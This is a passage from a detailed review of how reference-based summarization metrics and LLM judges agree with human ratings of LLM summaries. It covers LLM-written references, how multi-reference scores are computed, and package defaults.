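They left out system-level correlations because four systems are too few, but their published averages show how far human and metric rankings can diverge. Llama 3 had the lowest average rating over the four criteria (4.43), and the students picked it as the worst most often, yet it came first on ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU. Claude had the highest average rating (4.58) and came last on ROUGE-2 and BLEU. BERTScore ranked Claude first, but by only 0.07 points out of 100. The ROUGE-2 scores of all four models are within 1.3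 points of each other, so another set of references could easily reorder them.

### Good summaries are hard to rank

Researchers had seen signs of this problem before LLMs. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the human ratings used to test metrics came from the TAC contests of 2008 and 2009, and that newer systems were typically better than the best systems in those contests. Nobody had rated summaries in the range where the newer systems scored.

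Peyrard therefore tested whether the metrics at least agreed with one another in that range. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines its best results, produced about 1,760 summaries per topic that scored highly on each of five metrics in turn. Peyrard kept the summaries that beat LexRank, a standard program that selects sentences from the source, on at least one metric, which left about 100 per topic. The table shows Kendall's tau between metrics.

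| Summaries | ROUGE-2 with ROUGE-L | Lowest of the ten pairs | Highest of the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC summaries with human ratings | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| All generated summaries | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Generated summaries that beat LexRank | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0.28 |

Among the best summaries, those that scored higher on one metric often scored lower on another. The metrics therefore can't all be right, but without human ratings Peyrard couldn't tell which were wrong. Some of the disagreement also came from the selection rule, which removed summaries that scored badly on every metric but kept those that scored well on one and badly on the rest.

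Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment on the TAC data and on CNN/Daily Mail, but divided each document's summaries into a bottom, middle and top third by average score. The metrics disagreed within every third. For BERTScore and ROUGE-2, the taus were:

| Data | All summaries | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
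| TAC | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the metrics disagree because the scores fall in a narrow range, whether high or low. They also re-examined another of Peyrard's tests. For that test, Peyrard took the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric and measured what share of them beat it on every metric. The share shrank as the given summary improved, but Bhandari and colleagues got the same decline after replacing all the scores with random numbers.

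A narrow range also weakens a metric's agreement with people. Suppose a metric's scores correlate at r with human ratings over summaries of widely varying quality. If another group of summaries varies only u times as much in quality, and the metric's noise stays the same, the correlation in that group is

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

If a metric correlates with quality at r = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.28 when quality varies half as much and to 0.14 when it varies a quarter as much, even though the metric hasn't changed. The LLMs' average scores in GUMSum all lie between 4.07 and 4.82 on a five-point scale, so weak correlations there don't prove that the metrics have a special problem with LLM text. But anyone comparing two good LLMs has to work in this narrow range.

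### Scraped references and GPT-3

The second cause is poor references. The CNN/Daily Mail highlights scored below nearly all systems on n-gram metrics but did better on the other metrics that Casola and colleagues tried. On BERTScore, they scored close to the LLMs. On BLEURT, they beat every older system except GPT-2 but trailed all four LLMs. Neither result suggests that LLMs still fall short of the highlights.

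*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), the first large study of LLM summaries, showed how such references affect comparisons between models. It compared a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with two other models, BRIO and T0. BRIO held the best published scores on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum after training on their references. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including summarization on these two datasets. For the human test, three people picked the best and worst summaries of each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022.

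A majority of annotators picked GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. For the BBC articles, GPT-3 got 57%, T0 30% and BRIO 20%. (Ties were possible.) But GPT-3 scored lower than the other two models on the automatic metrics, which were computed on 500 articles from each standard test set.

| Test set | ROUGE-L, BRIO | ROUGE-L, GPT-3 | BERTScore, BRIO | BERTScore, GPT-3 |
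|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 31.4 | 24.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Daily Mail | 39.2 | 28.1 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| XSum | 41.0 | 20.6 | 90.1 | 86.9 |

Researchers had thought that ROUGE differences of about five points or more reflected human preferences. GPT-3 scored 7 to 20 points below BRIO on ROUGE-L. It also scored below the results that earlier papers report for copying an article's first three sentences.

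BRIO scored higher largely because it was trained on summaries in the same style as those in the test sets. Its CNN summaries copied heavily from the article and included many names and figures, as the highlights do, while GPT-3's gave fewer details and covered more of the article. T0's results support the same explanation. T0 outscored GPT-3 on the three datasets it was trained on, but GPT-3 scored slightly higher on Newsroom, the only one T0 was not trained on.

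The study is limited because the human ratings and the metric scores covered summaries of different articles, and because all three people agreed that GPT-3's summary was best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Several metrics that need no references also failed to reproduce the human ranking. Goyal and colleagues note that some of these were trained on the datasets' references, and that developers had tested the others only on older systems.

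### What better references change

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 systems, 16 of them versions or settings of LLMs, on 100 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Three crowd workers rated each summary and each scraped reference. The table gives the system-level Kendall's tau between each metric and the ratings, and the last column gives the ratings of the references. Faithfulness is the share of summaries whose facts match the article, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

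| Dataset and quality | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT | Rating of the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, coherence | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 3.20 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, relevance | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 3.94 |
| XSum, faithfulness | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| XSum, coherence | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 4.13 |
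| XSum, relevance | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 3.00 |

The metrics agreed best with human raters on relevance for CNN/Daily Mail and on coherence for XSum, the qualities in which each dataset's references were strong. The raters found only 37% of the XSum references faithful, and every metric ranked the systems on faithfulness slightly worse than chance for that dataset. So few references were faithful partly because XSum's builders used the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removed it from the article, so a reference can contain facts that the remaining text lacks.

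The team then paid six freelance writers to write new summaries of about 50 words for 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article. Raters gave these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness and 4.39 for coherence, compared with 0.64 and 3.59 for the scraped references. On XSum, the relationship between ROUGE-L and faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive when the freelancers' summaries were used as references. The earlier failure was therefore due to the scraped references and not to ROUGE alone.

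Good references still don't fully solve the problem, because the freelancers' summaries weren't better than the best LLM's. Six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them, and they preferred the freelancers and an instruction-trained GPT-3 about equally often. They barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), but each had fairly consistent preferences. One annotator had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words. That annotator still chose the LLM's summaries 57% of the time, although those copied much more from the articles. If people who write good references prefer a different kind of summary when they read, similarity to the references can't show which of two good summaries is better.

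### Newer tests

The newest LLMs whose summaries people rated in these studies are Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Later models probably write better summaries, which would make the references even worse by comparison. More recent papers mostly extend the tests to other languages and kinds of text.

In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected ratings of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summaries in eight languages, with about 400 news articles for each language. Because the ratings in a first trial clustered too closely to be useful, they damaged a third of the summaries on purpose, for example by replacing words with their dictionary forms or inserting an unrelated sentence. This widened the range of quality, which should have made scoring easier, but the metrics' correlations with the coherence ratings were still low.

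| Languages | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | COMET | Gemini as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Yoruba | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Japanese, Turkish | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Spanish, Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Arabic, Hebrew | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Arabic and Hebrew fuse several grammatical elements into one written word, so a small change in grammar stops two words from matching. When Mondshine and colleagues split words into smaller pieces before counting, ROUGE-1's correlation for these languages rose from −0.25 to 0.10. The negative correlation may also come partly from combining the two languages. The average coherence rating was 3.8 for Hebrew and 2.6 for Arabic, so a metric that gave Hebrew lower scores for purely linguistic reasons would appear to score good summaries lower. COMET, a metric from translation research, had the highest correlation for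 Arabic and Hebrew, but at 0.35 it is too weak for judging single summaries.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tested 14 metrics on seven collections of rated summaries and concluded that ROUGE and BLEU are mostly unfit for LLM summaries. Their data alone can't support that conclusion, since nearly all the summaries come from older systems. The exception is a new collection of 180 patent summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5. ROUGE-1 did well there, with a tau of 0.80 for accuracy, while BLEU got −0.80. But the published taus are consistent with a ranking of only five systems. In a ranking that small, a tau of 0.80 means one pair is in the wrong order, and it isn't statistically significant.

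Nguyen and colleagues suggest that word overlap works for patents because exact terms matter. For example, one model turned "RIBS", short for Radio Interface Based Synchronization, into "bribs". But BLEU also rewards exact terms, so this can't explain why the two metrics gave opposite rankings. Summary length might explain it, because the shorter summaries tended to leave out important claims, which a recall-focused metric would penalise and a precision-focused one would not.

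A low score can also come from the metric's scale or the length of the summaries. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a BERTScore F1 of only 0.41 (precision 0.34, recall 0.59) for GPT-4o summaries against SummEval's 11 references, and attributes it to paraphrasing and style. In *References Matter*, GPT-4o scored 90.1 out of 100 on the same articles, or about 41 after rescaling, so the two results probably agree. The low precision relative to recall also fits a difference in length, since the first paper's prompts asked for 80 or 120 tokens and the references average 43.

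The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) describes similar results for descriptions of computer code. In one study it covers, people judged the LLM's text best in 78% of cases, ahead of human-written text, while BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly with their preferences. But in another study, higher BLEU and METEOR scores did go with higher human ratings.

### What the metrics can still do

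The case for keeping reference-based metrics is that they can detect large differences in quality and run quickly on an ordinary computer. The same program with the same settings also always gives the same score, so other researchers can check it. Casola and colleagues list speed and reproducibility as reasons the metrics are popular, but don't recommend them for high-quality LLM output.

The metrics can also detect large differences in quality between systems of the same kind. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared only LLMs on CNN/Daily Mail, a ROUGE-L lead of more than five points usually came with better human ratings. Some of those LLMs had relevance ratings below 2 out of 5 and were easy to tell from the good ones. Peyrard warned that such easy cases make a metric look better than it is. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), a benchmark of models that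 range widely in ability, relies on BERTScore because it agreed best with human rankings of systems in tests where LLMs had written some of the references.

It is therefore sensible to use the metrics to compare a system with its own earlier version, keeping the prompt, length limit and references the same. If ROUGE-L falls from 34 to 20, the new version may be cutting off its output or answering in the wrong language, and the developer should read some summaries to find out. The cause may also be a difference in style, which largely explains why GPT-3 scored 20 points below BRIO on XSum. A gap of one or two points between two good LLMs does not justify any conclusion about quality.

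### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the article and rates the candidate summary on stated criteria without a reference, so a poor reference can't distort the rating and good paraphrases aren't penalized. Nguyen and colleagues had three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters rate summaries and took the majority vote. The table shows how well this vote and two reference-based metrics correlate with human ratings (Kendall's tau). The XSum row compares individual summaries from one system and the other rows compare systems, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

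| Texts and quality | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval), accuracy | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| News (SummEval), fluency | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| News (XSum), accuracy | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers, accuracy | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Government reports, coverage | 0.55 | −0.46 | 0.00 |

The judges did far better on news but lost their advantage on long documents. (The paper reports an average length of about 27,000 words for these documents, but it also reports 105 words for one-sentence XSum summaries, so the unit is probably characters and the true length about 4,500 words.) The judges' ratings also depend on the subject and the wording of the prompt, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did poorly as a judge in all eight languages that Mondshine and colleagues tested. The judges were small or early models, and stronger ones may do better, but nearly all the ratings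 in the table are for summaries from before LLMs. It is harder to tell how well a judge separates two good LLM summaries, and people often disagree about which is better.

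## Can references written by an LLM replace human ones?

References written by LLMs bring scores closer to human judgement than references scraped from news sites do. The published tests don't show that LLM references can match several good human ones, and nearly all of those tests use translations or summaries that predate LLMs.

LLM-written references are attractive mainly because they are faster to produce. A freelance writer needs about 15 minutes for one summary, while an LLM writes hundreds in a few hours, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. Some researchers have an LLM paraphrase an existing human reference, and others have it write new references from the source text.

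### Paraphrasing a human reference

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite a single human reference ten times. When they just asked for paraphrases, the model mostly swapped individual words, so they used ten different instructions. These told it to change the order, structure, voice, tense, tone or style of the sentences, rephrase them, use synonyms, or make them more or less formal. With these instructions, the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two paraphrases rose from 0.032 to 0.049. GPT-3.5 rated 94.6% of the new sentences as keeping the original meaning.

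They then scored each candidate against all 11 references and kept the best score. The table shows the results on WMT22, a collection of rated translations. The accuracy columns cover three language pairs and give the share of system pairs that a metric orders as people do. The tau columns compare metric scores with human ratings of individual Chinese–English translations. ChrF counts shared runs of characters, and Prism is a neural metric.

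| Metric | Accuracy, 1 reference | Accuracy, 11, maximum | Tau, 1 reference | Tau, 11, maximum | Tau, 11, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.166 |
| ChrF | 75.9% | 78.5% | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| Prism | 76.3% | 79.9% | 0.257 | 0.281 | 0.231 |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.339 |

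BLEU gained the most and the metrics that already recognise paraphrases gained the least, as with Zouhar and Bojar's human translations. Averaging the scores across references made four of the six metrics agree less with human judgements than using a single reference did.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. From the reference "Is there a way to punish him?", the ten instructions produced "Can he be punished in any way?" three times, the original sentence once, and "Was there a way to punish him?", which has the wrong tense. A bad paraphrase can lower the mean without affecting the maximum. Removing the paraphrases that GPT-3.5 judged to have a different meaning made almost no difference when the maximum was used. Averaging is more reasonable with human summaries, because each one reflects a different writer's choices.

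The choice of LLM also mattered. With Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) in place of GPT-3.5, the average gain in tau fell from 0.029 to 0.014.

For summaries, Tang and colleagues correlated the scores of single summaries in SummEval with human ratings. Adding an LLM's paraphrases of the references improved the correlation on almost all of the four criteria for ROUGE, BERTScore, a related embedding metric called MoverScore, and a ChatGPT judge that reads the reference. The ChatGPT judge still agreed with people far better than the other metrics did.

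### Writing references from the source

In *Towards Multiple References Era*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the source text and asked for several translations or summaries at once. The prompt could also include the human reference. They generated 40 references per sentence for WMT22 and 10 per article for SummEval.

To remove near-duplicates, they computed each reference's BLEU score against all the others and kept only those that scored below 35 out of 100. For neural metrics, they took the maximum over the references, because averaging and similar rules reduced agreement with people.

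With LLM references, accuracy on WMT22 system pairs rose from 70.8% to 76.6% for BLEU and from 84.7% to 86.4% for BLEURT. The SummEval experiments covered only ROUGE. The table gives its Spearman correlations with human ratings of single summaries, with and without the LLM references.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.122 → 0.184 | 0.159 → 0.160 | 0.107 → 0.106 | 0.256 → 0.253 |
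| ROUGE-2 | 0.099 → 0.165 | 0.171 → 0.184 | 0.107 → 0.124 | 0.185 → 0.284 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.104 → 0.120 | 0.144 → 0.161 | 0.107 → 0.125 | 0.240 → 0.242 |

Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but two of the 12 correlations fell slightly, and three others account for about three quarters of the total gain. All 12 remain weak. The paper doesn't state which human references the baseline used. If it used only the scraped highlights, part of the gain comes from reducing the influence of a poor reference, and ten good human summaries might have done as well or better. Researchers could test this with SummEval's crowd-written references.

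Another experiment in the same paper, on Chinese–English translation, shows how much the LLM depended on the human text. It used a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. Every row except the first used two references per sentence.

| References | Pearson's r, systems | Kendall's tau, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One human translation | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the human translation | 0.79 | 0.19 |
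| GPT-3.5, not shown it | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Commercial translation programs | 0.54 | 0.18 |

For scoring single sentences, GPT-3.5's references worked equally well whether or not it had seen the human translation. For comparing systems, they were slightly worse than one human translation unless GPT-3.5 had seen that translation. The system-level correlations are based on fewer than 20 data points, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.73 means little.

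Additional references also make it harder for a model to benefit from having seen the test data. Zeng and colleagues deliberately trained a translation system on a test set. This raised its BLEU score by 8.8 points with the original reference but by only 0.3 points with the LLM references. Its BLEURT score rose by 2.5 points with the original reference and still rose by 1.3 points with the LLM references. Additional references could help with summaries too, because the articles and highlights of CNN/Daily Mail have been public for years, so many LLMs have probably seen them in training.

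### Replacing scraped references

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* replaces the scraped reference for each article with one two-sentence summary by Qwen 1.5 (72 billion parameters) or Llama 2 (70 billion). It measures the metrics' system-level Kendall's tau with human ratings on SummEval and on the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum data of Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues. The table shows averages over the three collections.

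| Quality and metric | Scraped reference | Qwen 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Relevance, BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Relevance, BLEURT | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Coherence, ROUGE-L | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Coherence, BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Coherence, BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance improved greatly with references from either LLM. Agreement on coherence improved less, and on XSum it fell for all three metrics. For example, ROUGE-L's tau fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen and to 0.37 with Llama. XSum's scraped references were coherent but often irrelevant or unfaithful, so replacing them helped with relevance and faithfulness but hurt with coherence.

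The LLM references beat a low standard here. A comparison with the summaries that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid freelancers to write would be better, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Do single references undervalue summaries?

Rao, Aithal and Singh (2026), in *A Unified Multi-Reference Framework for Training and Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, observe that machine summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles are often closer in meaning to the article than the scraped reference is. Their framework measures this closeness with latent semantic indexing, an older technique that represents texts based on which words tend to occur together, and uses it to select references for both training and evaluation.

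Four summarisation models trained this way scored 2.1 to 2.6 ROUGE-1 points higher on CNN/Daily Mail. For evaluation, Rao and colleagues conclude that scoring against a single reference undervalues summaries by 3 to 5 ROUGE-1 points, and that 83 to 87% of the corrections reflect genuine quality.

A rise of 3 to 5 points does not by itself show that summaries were undervalued, since just adding a second reference raised the maximum score by 4.5 points in the earlier normal model example. The 83 to 87% comes from an analysis of how the scores are distributed. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, because they could show whether the summaries that gained most were also the better ones.

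The same caution applies to the example Tang and colleagues use to introduce their method, a translation whose BLEU score rises from 0.014 to 0.251 after they add three paraphrases. The translation is good, so the higher score is more appropriate, but a mediocre translation could also have gained. Only correlations with human ratings can show whether the added references help distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

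### Many wordings of the same facts

Paraphrasing a reference changes its words but not its choice of facts. Suppose the human reference is "police killed the gunman" and the LLM adds "officers shot the gunman dead". If we take the highest score over the references, the ROUGE-1 F1 of the candidate "officers shot the gunman" rises from 0.50 to 0.89. Another candidate, "two hostages escaped unhurt", scores 0 before and after. If both facts matter equally, the paraphrase has widened an unfair gap between the two candidates' scores.

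Van Halteren and Teufel found that factoid rankings based on two different single references agreed poorly. Adding accurate paraphrases of each reference would not improve this agreement, because they contain the same facts as the original. Paraphrased references may also help less with summaries than with translations, because translators have little choice of content.

An LLM that writes new summaries from the article can choose other facts, but LLMs' choices vary less than people's. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues compared pairs of summaries by four different LLMs with pairs by different people. The LLM summaries were far more alike, above all in meaning and syntax, so references from several models don't provide as much variety as references from several people. Part of the similarity may come from the prompt, because all four LLMs received the same instructions and wrote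 only one summary per text.

Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used 8,222 distinct tokens in its translations of a test set, while a human translator used 7,244. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model can use many different words across a test set and still choose much the same facts each time it summarises a particular article. Zeng and colleagues' filter doesn't solve this problem either, because it compares wording, so two references that report the same facts in different words both pass.

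### Favouring the model that wrote the references

If references come from GPT-3.5, other texts by GPT-3.5 may match them more closely for reasons unrelated to quality. This bias is hard to detect with SummEval's ratings, because the rated systems all predate LLMs and the only one related to GPT-3.5 is the much older GPT-2.

Some evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' study of leaked test data in Japanese–Chinese translation. They scored four systems against the human reference and then against multiple references that GPT-3.5 generated. One of the systems, BLOOMZ, had probably seen the test data in training.

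| System | BLEU, human reference | BLEU, multiple references | Gain in BLEU | Gain in BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 52.4 | 29.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude | 22.2 | 49.5 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary translation system | 27.1 | 52.8 | 25.7 | 5.2 |
| BLOOMZ | 34.5 | 49.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

GPT-3.5 gained most on BLEU. Its lead over Claude grew from 0.8 to 2.9 points, and it nearly caught up with the ordinary translation system. On BLEURT, Claude gained slightly more than GPT-3.5. We would expect the BLEU result if the references were biased towards the wording of the model that wrote them, but the paper has no human ratings of these translations, so GPT-3.5's higher score may instead be a more accurate measure of their quality.

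For summaries, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* allows a better check of whether references favour models from the same family as the one that wrote them. It gives BERTScores for 21 models on four datasets, once with references by Qwen 1.5 and once with references by Llama 2. If references do favour models from the same family, switching from Qwen's to Llama's should help the Llama models most and the Qwen models least.

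| Models scored | Average change after switching from Qwen's to Llama's references |
|---|---|
| Four Llama 3.2 models | +0.50 |
| Four Qwen 2 models | +0.89 |
| 13 other models | +0.56 |

The Qwen models gained most from the switch, so there is no sign of a general family bias. But the switch did affect the top of the ranking, where Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters, instruction-tuned) led Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini by an average of 0.06 points with Qwen's references and 0.73 with Llama's. The paper averages the two sets of scores to limit such effects. The check covers only BERTScore, and the models that wrote the references belong to an earlier generation than the models being evaluated.

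N-gram metrics are probably more vulnerable to machine-written references because they reward exact wording. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites a finding that references made by editing machine translations seem to inflate BLEU but not COMET. *StalePO* (2026) measured how close such edits stay to the original machine output, which is the source of this effect. In its English–Hindi data, the edited translations were closer to the output of the system that editors had corrected than to a newer LLM's output in 55.3% of cases, and closer to the newer LLM's output in less than half as many. A model trained on such edits scored 8.4 BLEU points above the LLM it was built from, and *StalePO* concludes that reference-based metrics had ranked the worse model higher.

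Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that each LLM's texts resemble one another, even on different topics, more than they resemble other LLMs' texts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a translation test and graded the results, each ranked itself first on average. These tests used no references, and much of the bias came from the grading. The source texts were mostly in languages for which LLMs have little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues expect model-specific habits to be minimal in languages such as English, where LLMs write more varied text.

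## How should a multi-reference score be computed and reported?

Two researchers can score the same summaries against the same references with the same metric and publish different numbers if their programs combine the references differently. Readers need to know how the references were combined and whether the ranking would hold for another sample of texts and references.

### What the packages do by default

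A small test shows how a ROUGE program handles several references. The candidate is "police killed the gunman", and the references are the same sentence, "the gunman was shot by police" and "officers shot the armed man". The ROUGE-1 F1 is 1.00 if the program keeps the best score, 0.87 if it jackknifes the best score, 0.61 if it averages the three scores and 0.59 if it pools the match counts.

The table shows what each package's default rule gives on this test, worked out by hand. Google's rouge_score is a Python rewrite of Lin's Perl script, and Hugging Face's evaluate library calls it. TorchMetrics and Ignite are add-ons for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, and Ignite's code is in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.nlp.rouge*. *ROUGE.js* is the JavaScript version on npm. In the last three rows, *sacreBLEU* computes BLEU, NLTK computes METEOR, and *bert score* is the original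 BERTScore program.

| Package | Default with several references | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's ROUGE 1.5.5 | Pools the match counts | 0.59 |
| Google's rouge_score | Keeps the best reference | 1.00 |
| Hugging Face evaluate | Passes them to rouge_score | 1.00 |
| TorchMetrics | Keeps the reference with the best F1 (average optional) | 1.00 |
| PyTorch Ignite | Pools the match counts (best recall optional) | 0.53 |
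| Deutsch and Roth's SacreROUGE, "evaluate" command | Runs ROUGE 1.5.5 | 0.59 |
| Deutsch and Roth's SacreROUGE, "score" command | Jackknifes the result of ROUGE 1.5.5 | 0.60 |
| *ROUGE.js* | Jackknifes | 0.87 |
| *sacreBLEU* | Accepts matches from any reference | – |
| NLTK's METEOR | Keeps the best reference | – |
| *bert score* | Keeps the best precision, recall and F1, each on its own | – |

The figure for ROUGE.js assumes that it jackknifes the best score, as Lin's paper describes, since its documentation doesn't specify this.

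Ignite's 0.53 is lower than the official script's 0.59, although both pool the counts. Ignite's F-score has a weight called alpha, and at its default of 0 the formula reduces to recall. In the documentation's example, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and the "F" is also 0.4, while a balanced F1 would be 0.44. Researchers who publish the default F-score are reporting recall, which long summaries can inflate.

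Google's package page does not mention scoring against several references. The rule in the table comes from Hugging Face's *Metric Card for ROUGE*, which gives an example with two candidates, "hello there" and "general kenobi". The first has the references "hello" and "there", and its F1 is 0.67 against either. The second has the references "general kenobi" and "general yoda", and scores 1 and 0.5. The printed result is 0.8333, the average of the best scores, 0.67 and 1. Averaging over the references would have given 0.71. The example also contains an easy mistake, because "hello" and "there" look like one reference split into words. The program treats each word as a complete summary and returns a plausible score without a warning.

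Programs also require different layouts for the references. According to Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score*, the original sacreBLEU groups them by reference and TorchMetrics groups them by candidate. For 100 texts with five references each, sacreBLEU takes five lists of 100 and TorchMetrics takes 100 lists of five. A researcher can check the layout by submitting one of each text's references as the candidate, which must give a BLEU score of 100.

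Documentation can be wrong about whether a program uses the extra references. In *No max over multiple references?*, glecorve, a user of Hugging Face's METEOR, noticed that the documentation asked for "a list of references for each prediction" while the code compared each candidate with only one. The maintainers confirmed this and later fixed it.

### How often papers leave out the settings

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) searched about 100,000 papers on machine learning and language technology from 2002 to 2022 and found 2,834 that compute ROUGE. Of these, 35% cited a ROUGE package, 5% listed its settings, 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation, and 6% reported resampling or a significance test. Grusky counted a paper as reproducible if it named a package and its settings, named a package that has no settings, or released complete evaluation code. Only 20% passed. Grusky compares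 this with the 39% of psychology studies that other teams managed to replicate, but those teams repeated the experiments, while Grusky checked whether the necessary details were available and did not run the code.

To measure how much the missing details matter, Grusky took one system, which returns the first three sentences of an article, and scored it on CNN/Daily Mail under different settings. The table shows the change from the official script's default F1, in points out of 100.

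| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Ignore common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Leave out sentence breaks | none | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall as F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Weight recall more (β = 1.2) | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| *Average gap among the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone changes ROUGE-1 by three times the average gap among the best models, and a package update can change the stemming setting without the researcher's knowledge. One popular package had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and from August 2020 applied it by default. The published scores of the summarisation model BART appear to come from the middle period, so running the package today gives different numbers.

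Grusky also tested 17 packages against the official script on about 13,000 summaries. Only the SacreROUGE wrapper always matched it, and SacreROUGE also includes a second ROUGE program with the same name that does not always match. Of the papers that cite a package, 76% cite one with errors. Assuming that papers without a citation used faulty packages at the same rate as papers with one, Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used them.

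That figure includes both trivial and very large errors. Without stemming, Google's package reproduced every ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score exactly. It offers two versions of ROUGE-L. The version for summaries of several sentences (rougeLsum) was also exact, but the one that ignores sentence breaks (rougeL) differed from the official score for 97% of summaries. Another package treats every letter as a word. With it, Grusky raised the ROUGE-1 of the three-sentence system from 40.3 to 73.9, above the 47.8 of BRIO, the best model in the comparison.

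Even the official script has had bugs. Lin's README records that the first 1.5 releases left the last text out of every average.

Grusky tested only single references, because CNN/Daily Mail has one per article and many packages can't handle more. These counts therefore omit errors in combining references. One such error is in *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*, part of a package for scoring audio captions, which computes an F-score from the best precision and the best recall over all references. Suppose a ten-word candidate shares nine words, in order, with a 15-word reference and six with a seven-word reference. Its F-scores with β = 1.2 are 0.69 and 0.73, but the package would combine the precision from the first reference with the recall from the second and report 0.87. A Microsoft package also sets β to 1.2, which Grusky traced to its programmers apparently confusing the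 weight in the F-score with a parameter of ROUGE-W.

### Steps before the resampling

1. Use the same references for every system and the same number for every text. Hugging Face's code accepts a different number for each text and makes no adjustment, so under the maximum, texts with more references tend to score higher. If some texts have nine references and others have four, score them all with four, averaging over every possible set of four.
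2. Choose the rule for combining references before seeing the results, and name it. For ROUGE, the mean is the better default, since Casola and colleagues found that it gave more stable rankings than the maximum. Researchers normally take the maximum for METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT. Both rules use the same individual scores, so it costs almost nothing to compute the second as a check.
3. Record the package, its version and every setting that changes the score. For ROUGE, these include stemming, sentence splitting, and whether the number is precision, recall or F1. For BERTScore and BLEURT, they include the checkpoint, meaning the exact trained model.
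4. If the paper also scores human summaries under the maximum, score the systems with the jackknife, so that systems and people both face one reference fewer. Mark these scores as jackknifed.
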